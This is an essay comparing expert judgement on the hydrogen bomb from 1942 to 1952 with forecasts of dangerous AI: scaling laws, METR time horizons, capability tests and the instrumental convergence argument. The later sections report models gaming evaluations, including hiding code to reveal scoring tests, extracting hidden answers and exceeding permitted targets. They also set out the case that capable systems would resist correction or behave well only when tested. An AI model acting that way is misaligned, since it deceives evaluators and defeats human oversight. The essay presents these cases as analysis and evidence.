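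In the first design, which physicists called the Super, a fission bomb would ignite a mass of deuterium, which would then keep burning by itself. By February 1944 theorists at Los Alamos feared that the deuterium would lose heat too quickly, because its electrons would pass their energy to the surrounding radiation. They proposed adding tritium, which ignites more easily but is very hard to make. This version never worked, and nobody came up with a workable idea until 1951.

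### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

If a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, it might also ignite the air. Oppenheimer, Teller and other physicists discussed this possibility at Berkeley in July 1942, according to the Department of Energy. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the hydrogen bomb debate, reports that Teller's first equations were very rough and made fusion look so easy that a bomb might also ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. More realistic calculations that summer indicated that this would not happen.

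Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen, the main gas in air, would fuse. The physicists could still put a limit on the danger, because a fusion fire spreads only if the hot gas gains energy faster than it loses it. In outline, the calculation runs:

1. Assume that nitrogen nuclei fuse as often as their size and mutual repulsion could possibly allow.
2. Work out how much energy this would release each second at a given temperature.
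3. Work out how much energy the hot air would lose each second as radiation.
4. Repeat this for every temperature the fire might reach. If the loss is always larger than the gain, the fire goes out.

The true rate of fusion can only be lower than the rate assumed in the first step, so not knowing the exact figure does not weaken the conclusion. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a full version of the argument at Los Alamos in 1946. They found that the losses always exceeded the gains and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they wanted more work on the problem, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

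Hans Bethe, who had checked the first calculations in 1942, later insisted that there had never been a real possibility of igniting the air. Arthur Compton sounded less sure. In an interview published in 1959, he reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance had exceeded about three in a million. Some people now cite that figure as a model for calculating the risk of losing control of AI. But comparing energy gains and losses doesn't produce odds of that kind, so the figure is better evidence of how much risk Compton would accept than of what anyone had calculated.

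The designers of the Super faced the same question about energy gains and losses, but they needed to know the actual rates, not just an upper limit, because the fuel had to keep burning and the balance was close.

### What Bush and Conant told Stimson

According to Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, Bush and Conant discussed the possibility of enormously powerful hydrogen bombs, the limits of secrecy and the danger of a global arms race. They proposed that all countries exchange scientific information freely through an international organisation. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* adds that this organisation would have had access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world.

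Galison and Bernstein write that the two men hoped the prospect of a hydrogen bomb would persuade Stimson and Roosevelt to consider international control. It strengthened their argument because such a weapon would make an arms race more dangerous. It also made the American lead look less secure, since a country behind on fission bombs might still build a hydrogen bomb first.

Estimates of how long the Super would take were vague but fairly short. A week after the memorandum, Teller told Washington that it would probably become feasible "a relatively short time" after the first fission bomb, and that about 100 scientists and technicians could do the work. In May 1945 Conant urged Bush to support both an all-out research programme on the Super and an international armament commission, and wrote that they had "about 5-10 years to do both!"

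Other advisers used the prospect of a hydrogen bomb to argue only for building one. In December 1944 a committee under the physical chemist Richard Tolman reported that bombs ten thousand times as powerful as fission weapons "may even be feasible". The committee recommended developing them after the war, because an enemy who had them might decide a war in a single day, before declaring it.

In the memorandum, two very well-informed men used the Super, an unproven weapon, as an argument for control. Their case for inspection would have held even if the Super had turned out to be impossible, because they expected a fission bomb within a year.

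Bush went further in October 1944, when he suggested to Conant that biologists from all countries share information through an international organisation, so that no country could secretly prepare for biological warfare. He thought the future danger depended on "how biological matters develop". Wellerstein (2012), in *Biological Warfare*, writes that Bush also meant this as a trial run for atomic control, which he could not discuss openly. Wellerstein finds the idea too optimistic, because a government can send some scientists to conferences while others work in secret.

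Stimson was not yet persuaded in the autumn of 1944, and neither he nor Bush passed the atomic proposal on to Roosevelt.

### Opposition while the prospects looked good

After Hiroshima, the government's panel of scientific advisers (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton) turned against the hydrogen bomb. In August 1945 they still described the bomb's technical prospects as "quite favorable", but in September they recommended against developing it. Compton explained that they would rather lose a war than win one through the human disaster such a weapon would cause.

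Teller disagreed. In October he wrote to Fermi that the United States could build the bomb in five years, and that if the bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it. He also argued that international control would be more stable if governments knew the full extent of the problem. He saw research on the bomb as part of preparing for control, whereas the panel hoped to avoid having the bomb at all.

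In April 1946 a conference at Los Alamos judged the detailed design "on the whole workable" and concluded that a Super could probably be built. It expected simple changes to fix anything that proved wrong. The conference was mistaken, but this took more than four years to become clear, partly because so few people were working on the problem. Teller later counted only three senior physicists who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of eleven months.

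### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort on the Super as large as the Manhattan Project if necessary. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, who met in Washington at the end of October. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that an imaginative and concerted effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". It declined to give odds for any particular design, explaining that theory could not settle whether a design would work and that no experiment short of a full test would add much. Many tests might be needed before anyone found a workable design or showed that none existed.

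All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs, which made it useful mainly for destroying whole cities. They could not tell whether it would be cheaper than fission bombs for the same area of damage. Making tritium for it would also use up reactor neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium.

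The members disagreed about what the United States should promise:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Conant, Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith, Oliver Buckley | Fermi, I. I. Rabi |
| Commitment | Never build it, whatever the Soviet Union does | Invite all nations to pledge not to build it, with the American position depending on the response |
| Main reason | It might become "a weapon of genocide" | It is "an evil thing considered in any light" |
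| If the Soviet Union builds one | Atomic bombs are enough for retaliation | Atomic bombs are enough for retaliation, and a test could probably be detected |

Both groups based arguments on the technical uncertainty. Fermi and Rabi reasoned that nobody could develop the bomb without testing it, and that other countries would very probably detect a test, so a pledge would be worth something even without inspectors. The majority wrote that it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the weapon, and that the world would be better off without a demonstration. Every other government would learn from a successful American test that the weapon was possible.

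This is the clearest evidence in the hydrogen bomb case against the objection from certainty. Eight people who knew the subject as well as anyone in the West recommended restraint when they had no design they trusted and thought the odds of success were only somewhat better than even. Fermi and Rabi also proposed an international agreement under the same uncertainty.

The committee was unsure whether the Super would work, but it had little doubt about what the weapon would do if it worked. By 1949 its members knew what atomic bombs had done to two Japanese cities. The Super's trigger, a fission bomb, also already existed. People who argue for controls on a technology with no such predecessor have to establish its effects as well as its likelihood.

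The odds alone did not lead the members to their conclusion. Most of them had supported slow research on the Super since 1947, and Galison and Bernstein complain that the members never explained why they turned against it once others proposed to speed it up. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. He later credited much of his change of mind to Conant, whose objections were moral.

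### The same odds and the opposite advice

Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, gave the hydrogen bomb "better than a 50-50 chance" of success, almost exactly the committee's figure. He recommended developing it with the highest priority. He argued that the Soviet Union could build one and that its government would not hold back for moral reasons.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, rejected the moral distinction between fission and hydrogen bombs. He asked Truman what difference it made whether one hydrogen bomb or 143 fission bombs destroyed the same thousand square miles. In a letter the State Department later published, he estimated that development would cost $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of what the Manhattan Project cost. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, said it would be "intolerable"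 for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not.

The commission split three to two against the weapon. But all five members told Truman that public discussion was necessary, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. They wanted the president to supply the facts because they expected leaks and irresponsible guesses otherwise.

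So the two sides mostly agreed about the odds. They disagreed about Soviet intentions and about whether the bomb would make the United States safer, and better physics could not have resolved those disagreements.

Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would work on the hydrogen bomb. The next day he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had attended the 1946 conference, had been spying for the Soviet Union. On 10 March he secretly ordered preparations for production, before scientists had established that they could build the bomb. In a poll that month, 68 per cent of Americans favoured seeking international control before going ahead, although more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail.

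### The design fails and another replaces it

By mid-1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had shown how hard the Super would be to ignite, and his work with Fermi indicated that the deuterium, once lit, would not keep burning. The estimate of how much tritium it needed had also grown so much that the reactors to make it would cost $250 million. Gordon Dean, the commission's new chairman, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 ordinary atomic bombs.

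In September most members of the General Advisory Committee doubted that the Super would work soon, or at all. A panel under Oppenheimer then advised that a hydrogen bomb was unlikely within five years. Strauss suspected that people who had lost the moral argument were now finding technical reasons for delay. But Teller had no technical answer to these doubts when he defended the project to the committee that autumn, and he could offer little except determination.

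On 9 March 1951 Ulam and Teller issued a secret report proposing a different approach. The fission bomb would compress the fuel instead of merely heating it, using energy carried by X-rays from the explosion. In compressed fuel the nuclei are closer together and collide more often, so more of them fuse before the fuel cools or flies apart. This removed many of the old difficulties at once. Oppenheimer, who later called the idea "technically sweet", supported it at a meeting in Princeton that June.

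### The proposal to postpone the first test

In the late spring of 1952 the State Department asked a panel to consider long-term arms control with the Soviet Union. Its members included Oppenheimer, Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. They tried to prevent the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, due that autumn, and proposed that neither country test such a weapon.

The panel's argument resembled the one Fermi and Rabi had made in 1949. Nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without tests, so a ban on testing would work as a ban on the weapon. The panel members also thought an agreement might still be possible before the first test, much as Bohr had thought about the atomic bomb in 1944. But the bomb was now much more likely to work, which did not help their case. Galison and Bernstein find that the panel had no support in Washington, where the secretary of state and the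 military leaders wanted the weapon. Truman separately tried to delay the test by a few days to keep it out of the presidential election, and even that failed.

Some later evidence suggests that a delay would have been fairly safe. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, but it did not test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, three years after the American test. Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States might have missed a chance to prevent the race. The three-year gap supports the claim that the Americans were ahead, but it doesn't show that Stalin would have agreed to a ban or kept to one.

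### How the estimates compare with the test

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device, code-named Mike, in the Pacific on 1 November 1952.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| October 1944 | Teller | Probably feasible soon after the first fission bomb |
| May 1945 | Oppenheimer | At least three years; 10 to 100 million tons of TNT |
| October 1945 | Teller | Five years |
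| March 1947 | Oppenheimer | No answer within five years, but a full analysis some time between 1952 and 1967 |
| October 1949 | General Advisory Committee | Better than even within five years; 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs |
| Around the end of 1950 | Oppenheimer's panel | Unlikely within five years |
| October 1951 | General Advisory Committee | A test might be possible within a year |
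| November 1952 | Outcome | About 10 million tons, roughly 700 times the Hiroshima bomb |

The Americans tested Mike three years and two days after the committee's report. The device was the size of a house, so it was not yet a usable weapon, but in March 1954, still within the five years, they tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what its designers had predicted.

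Predictions of the hydrogen bomb's power were much more accurate than predictions of its date. The range of yields Oppenheimer gave in May 1945 included the yield achieved seven years later, because yield depended mainly on how much fuel the designers used. The date was harder to predict because it depended on when someone thought of a workable design. Teller blamed the delay on lack of support and thought the bomb could have been built four years earlier, but adding staff to the original Super would not have helped, because that design could not work.

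One success cannot show that "better than even" was the right probability in 1949. The design described in the committee's report failed, and fourteen months after the report a panel with the same chairman thought success within five years unlikely. But the committee had estimated the chance that a determined group of able people would find some way to build a hydrogen bomb, not the chance that this particular design would work. Such a group found a way less than seventeen months after the report.

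## What forecasts of dangerous AI rest on

The General Advisory Committee based its 1949 odds for the hydrogen bomb on its members' judgement, not a formula. People who expect dangerous AI capabilities also rely on judgement, but they support it with formulas for how models improve with size, trends in measured ability, tests for specific dangerous skills, and theoretical arguments about how very capable systems would behave. Frisch and Peierls's calculation is a useful standard for these forecasts because it combined a known mechanism, a formula and inputs that a laboratory could measure.

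### Scaling laws

A language model begins its training by predicting text one fragment at a time. Its training error, or loss, is high when it gives a low probability to the fragment that actually comes next. Scaling laws are formulas that predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted this one to several hundred training runs:

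loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. The 1.69 is the error that no amount of training removes, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion text fragments, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes about a hundred times as much computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81. Other researchers later corrected the constants but kept the form of the equation.

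Scaling laws resemble the physics of the bomb in that small experiments give information about something much larger. OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The inputs are easy to measure, but theorists have several explanations of why the loss falls in this way and no agreed derivation. Peierls derived his formula from the way neutrons move and multiply, whereas the DeepMind team chose a plausible equation and fitted the constants to data.

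The main limitation is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Someone who knows that it will fall from 1.94 to 1.81 still can't tell whether the larger model will be able to break into a bank's computers. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on some programming problems, but it reported that other abilities remained hard to predict. And the formula covers only the first stage of training. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics came from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

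### The time horizon

Forecasters who want to predict abilities therefore measure them directly. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the graph but quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. This is not how long the model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has five steps:

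1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs each model six times on every task.
4. It fits a curve to the results. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve is log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β describes how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer.
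5. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Year | 50 per cent horizon | Range of uncertainty |
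|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | new set of tasks, with human times mostly estimated |

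The ranges widened in early 2026 because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the analysis had lowered some recent horizon estimates by up to 20 per cent, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

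*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's results from a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian question what the unit means in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They point out that the horizon is a statistical estimate, not a physical quantity like the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. They also found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

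The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

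### Extending the trend to a working year

Suppose that the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, and that someone wants to know when it will reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, uses the same two milestones. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 50. Since log₂ 50 is about 5.64, that takes 5.64 doublings, and the date depends on how long each one takes:

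| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January estimate of the trend since 2024 | 16 to 17 months | April 2028 |
| 3.6 months | METR's November update | 20 months | July 2028 |
| 131 days | The trend since 2023 | 24 months | November 2028 |
| 196 days | The trend since 2019 | 36 months | Late 2029 |
| 285 days | The trend since 2023, with no further growth in computing power | 53 months | Spring 2031 |

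The last row uses a figure from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which attributes 46 per cent of the growth in horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to 131/0.46, or about 285. The date therefore depends partly on decisions about spending, as it did with the Manhattan Project.

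A wrong starting point matters less than a wrong doubling time. If the true horizon is smaller than estimated by a factor of k, the forecast capability arrives log₂ k doublings later. The factor of 2.3 from the robustness check adds 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the latest pace. Frisch and Peierls's formula was much more sensitive to error, because it cubed any error in the cross-section.

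The larger problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Faisal gives the real horizon at Google as about nine minutes. If these ratios stayed constant, the dates in the table would be about a year and a half later at the latest pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the horizon for real work would also take longer to double. He acknowledges several objections, including that some of the tasks inside the companies may have been impossible.

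Other results from November 2026 also suggest that models fall short on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Hong's research organisation, Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Models' judgement is improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated one recent model "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

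### Why the trend might bend

METR's trend has a formula and measurable inputs but no known mechanism to explain it. Nguyen and Fithian note that the release dates play no part in the statistical model, so the exponential growth is a purely empirical finding. Nobody has derived the 3.6-month figure from anything more basic. Extending the trend means assuming that whatever produced it will continue.

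The trend might not continue. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post from early that year, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and attributed the recent speed to rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that spending had become a large share of the total and could no longer grow so fast. By November growth had not slowed. Time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

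AI could also speed up its own development. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If this continues, the old doubling times are too long.

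Outsiders cannot check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The Manhattan Project was far more secretive, but a physicist with the published data could still have repeated Frisch and Peierls's calculation.

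### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A long time horizon does not by itself make a model dangerous. To find out whether a model could help with an attack, testers give it the kind of work the attack would involve, such as breaking into a copy of a computer network or finding out why a laboratory procedure has failed. Some testers compare novices who have the model's help with novices who have only the internet.

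A test like this measures what a model can already do, so for that model it can replace a forecast. If a model can already break into realistic systems, people no longer need to argue about whether an AI system could ever do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so at least one AI system can already do what that test measures.

Passing a test of dangerous capabilities does not show how much harm would follow. A real attacker faces defenders who respond and may have AI of their own. Someone who gets good advice about a pathogen still has to obtain materials and carry out the work without being caught. The test also cannot show how much further a model's abilities go once it scores 100 per cent.

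Failure on a test is harder to interpret than success, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right instructions and tools to bring it out. Testers often have little time. For example, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and five tasks for its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 before release. A low score also gives little assurance about the next model, which may be released within a few months.

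Models also cheat on evaluations. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

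The nearest equivalent in the bomb project was the measurement of small samples. Every nucleus of uranium-235 is the same, so a cross-section measured on a speck holds for a lump of any size. Unrepresentative samples could still mislead physicists, as plutonium from the cyclotron did because it was purer than plutonium from a reactor. AI testers face this problem with every new model, and they have no theory for working out which differences matter.

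### Ability and inclination

Misuse depends mostly on what a system can do, because a person supplies the intention. Loss of control also depends on what the system tends to do. METR's summary for Opus 5.5 covers the model's effect on AI research and explicitly excludes its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

A model's inclinations hardly matter if it lacks the abilities it would need to escape correction, so weak abilities can still rule out loss of control. METR (2025) regarded its assessment of GPT-5 as a big step forward in judging whether new or near-future models posed a catastrophic risk of this kind. But this reassurance weakens as models improve, and developers then need evidence about how the models behave.

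OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This improvement shows that developers can change such behaviour a great deal from one model to the next.

A model that never fails in testing may still fail on rare occasions in use. If it behaves well in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand trials without a failure, the rate could still be about three in a thousand. Lowering that limit to three in a million, the probability Arthur Compton reportedly gave for igniting the atmosphere, would take a million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the situations the model will meet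 in use, including any in which it has far more opportunity to do harm than a tester would allow.

### The theoretical argument for loss of control

Concern about loss of control is older than these tests. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the main argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it a few years later under the name instrumental convergence. It runs roughly as follows:

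1. A very capable system pursues some goal over a long period.
2. Whatever the goal is, certain things usually help: staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, and having more money, computers and influence.
3. A system that can work this out has a reason to seek those things, and to resist people who would stop it or change its goal.
4. Developers cannot yet reliably give a system exactly the goals they want, or check which goals it has.
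5. A capable enough system may therefore resist correction, and may succeed.

A simple calculation shows why the second step is plausible. Suppose an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, being switched off comes first one time in ten. With 99 other outcomes, it comes first one time in a hundred. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind for idealised agents that always choose the best available option.

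The main objection is that developers train models on enormous numbers of examples of following instructions, accepting correction and stopping when told to, rather than picking goals at random. Counting all possible goals does not show which ones this training tends to produce. The first step is also open to doubt, because a system might do long and difficult work without pursuing any fixed goal beyond the task.

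Recent evidence partly supports both sides. When GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions or went beyond its permitted target, it was getting around restrictions to finish a task, which is the sort of behaviour the argument predicts. But these were short-lived shortcuts and do not show a lasting wish for power. The fall from 48 per cent to zero supports the objection that training matters more than a count of possible goals. A defender of the argument can reply that a model that wanted power and understood its situation would also behave well in tests. That is possible, but it would make good test results nearly useless as evidence. Anyone who relies on this reply should therefore say what other observation would count against the argument.

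In 1934, Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction but had not found an element that could sustain one. Theorists of power-seeking are in a somewhat similar position, because they know how a certain kind of agent would behave but not whether training produces such agents. Physicists could test an element by bombarding it and counting the neutrons it released, whereas AI researchers have no comparably direct way to measure a model's goals.

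### No counterpart to critical mass

| Evidence | Is there a mechanism? | Is there a formula? | Can anyone measure the inputs? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls's calculation | Yes, fission by fast neutrons | Yes, derived from physics | Yes, with a small sample of uranium-235 | Cost and date |
| Scaling laws | Only partly understood | Yes, fitted to data | Yes | Which abilities appear |
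| Time horizon | None for the growth | Yes, fitted to data | Yes, but poorly for long tasks | Which length is dangerous, and whether the trend continues |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Not needed for the model tested | No | Yes | Harm in the real world, and later models |
| Argument for loss of control | Yes, if the system pursues long-term goals | Only for idealised agents | No | Whether training produces such goals |

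AI researchers have no number like the critical mass, which physicists could use to tell where the dangerous region began. A horizon of 2,000 hours is a convenient milestone, but nobody has shown that a model with that horizon is dangerous, or that one with a 200-hour horizon is safe.

For misuse, governments and companies can at least choose a threshold. They might decide that a model is too dangerous to release if it raises a novice's chance of completing certain laboratory steps above some level. People would disagree about the level, but testers could measure whether a model crosses it.

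Loss of control is much harder to treat this way. The threshold would be the point where people can no longer stop or correct a system, which depends on the system's abilities and goals, how many copies are running, what they have access to, and how well people are watching. Critical mass also depends on the surroundings, but Perrin could include a surrounding layer in his equation, whereas nobody has an equation for people's ability to keep control.

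In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate, before releasing their systems, the probability of losing control of them, as Arthur Compton reportedly did for the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could assess that risk because they could put an upper limit on the rate of fusion in air. Nobody knows how to set a similar limit on what a very capable AI system might do.

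The closest thing to a critical point in current research is the point at which AI does enough of the work of improving AI that progress could feed on itself, somewhat as a chain reaction does once each neutron produces more than one successor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives formulas for this, but some of the inputs are very uncertain. Its range for yearly growth in efficiency on a fixed task is 0.42 to 2.02, a factor of nearly five. The National Academy of Sciences committee was just as unsure of the fission cross-section in 1941, but its members knew that a tiny sample would settle it. No small experiment would do the same for AI research. Even if progress did feed on itself, people would not necessarily lose control of the result.

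### Do the dangers of AI depend more on theory?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the accident risks of AI more "theory dependent" than nuclear ones. They also expect AI's risks to be harder to manage, because a bomb or a power station is not a complex system that adapts. Most of the negotiations they study took place after the world had seen atomic bombs destroy two cities. Klyman and Piliero similarly note that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has not yet caused mass deaths.

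These points are mostly about how easily people can grasp a danger, which is different from how likely it is. Bohr's warning in 1944 depended on theory too, since nobody had seen an atomic explosion. But Churchill could picture a much bigger bomb without following the physics. A minister who hears about losing control of AI has to follow several steps of argument just to understand what the danger is supposed to be. Hacking and biological weapons, which governments already worry about, are much easier to grasp.

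Some critics go further and say that fears of AI rest on a philosophical premise. When anyone points out that people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technology, or that practical obstacles usually slow it down, those who fear AI reply that AI is different. The critics say this reply comes from an idea of what intelligence must be able to do, not from observation. If enough intelligence can overcome every obstacle, and the good behaviour of present systems does not count as evidence, then no evidence could count against the premise.

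The complaint is fair against some versions of the argument for loss of control. It has much less force against trends and tests, which could have turned out otherwise. For example, time horizons could have stopped growing at an hour. A new technology can also be an exception to the historical record. In 1940, judging by every earlier explosive, a single bomb could not destroy the centre of a city. Frisch and Peierls had good reason to set that record aside because they could describe the mechanism that made uranium-235 different and say how to test it. People who say that AI is different need to do the same, and they have done it better for what AI systems will be able to do than for whether those systems will resist correction.

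One reply to the critics is that human brains are physical objects that run on about 20 watts, so the laws of nature allow general intelligence. This gives AI forecasters stronger grounds for thinking the technology is possible in principle than Szilard had in 1934. Rutherford could take comfort from the fact that the earth had never exploded, but nature has already produced intelligence. The reply does not show whether or when present methods will reach general intelligence, or whether a machine that had it would be hard to control.

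Another reply is that engineers have often succeeded without a theory. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of their efficiency in 1824. Developers likewise built today's AI systems largely by trial and error, and still cannot explain in detail how they work. The lack of a theory is therefore a poor reason to think a capability will not arrive.

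The lack of a theory is also no reason to think that dangerous capabilities will appear. The alchemists whom Bohr contrasted with modern physicists had no theory either, and they never made gold. Unlike the alchemists, the steam engineers had working engines, which did more work for each ton of coal as the decades passed. AI developers have working systems that improve every few months, so for abilities such as hacking they are much closer to the steam engineers. For loss of control there is less of a record to extend, since researchers have so far seen models break rules to finish a task, but not a system that people tried and failed to stop.

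## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

Since 2016 researchers have asked thousands of people what AI systems will be able to do and when, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check the forecasts against events. Most forecasts of test scores and mathematical results were too cautious. Forecasts about jobs and laboratory work have a more mixed record, and some well-known ones were much too early.

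### Mathematics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on the questions' subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had predicted political events unusually well in earlier contests. The institute's report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have come due. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI systems later achieved.

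| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four questions were not independent, because anyone who expected slow progress would get all four wrong. The results are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the questions had been independent, the probability of all four results would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

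The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024, the superforecasters by a factor of 32 and the experts by a factor of 60, so they were not simply sceptical about new technology.

The next target, the Millennium Prize Problems, was much harder. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving these seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys regularly, about them. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast of 277 experts was a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by 2040.

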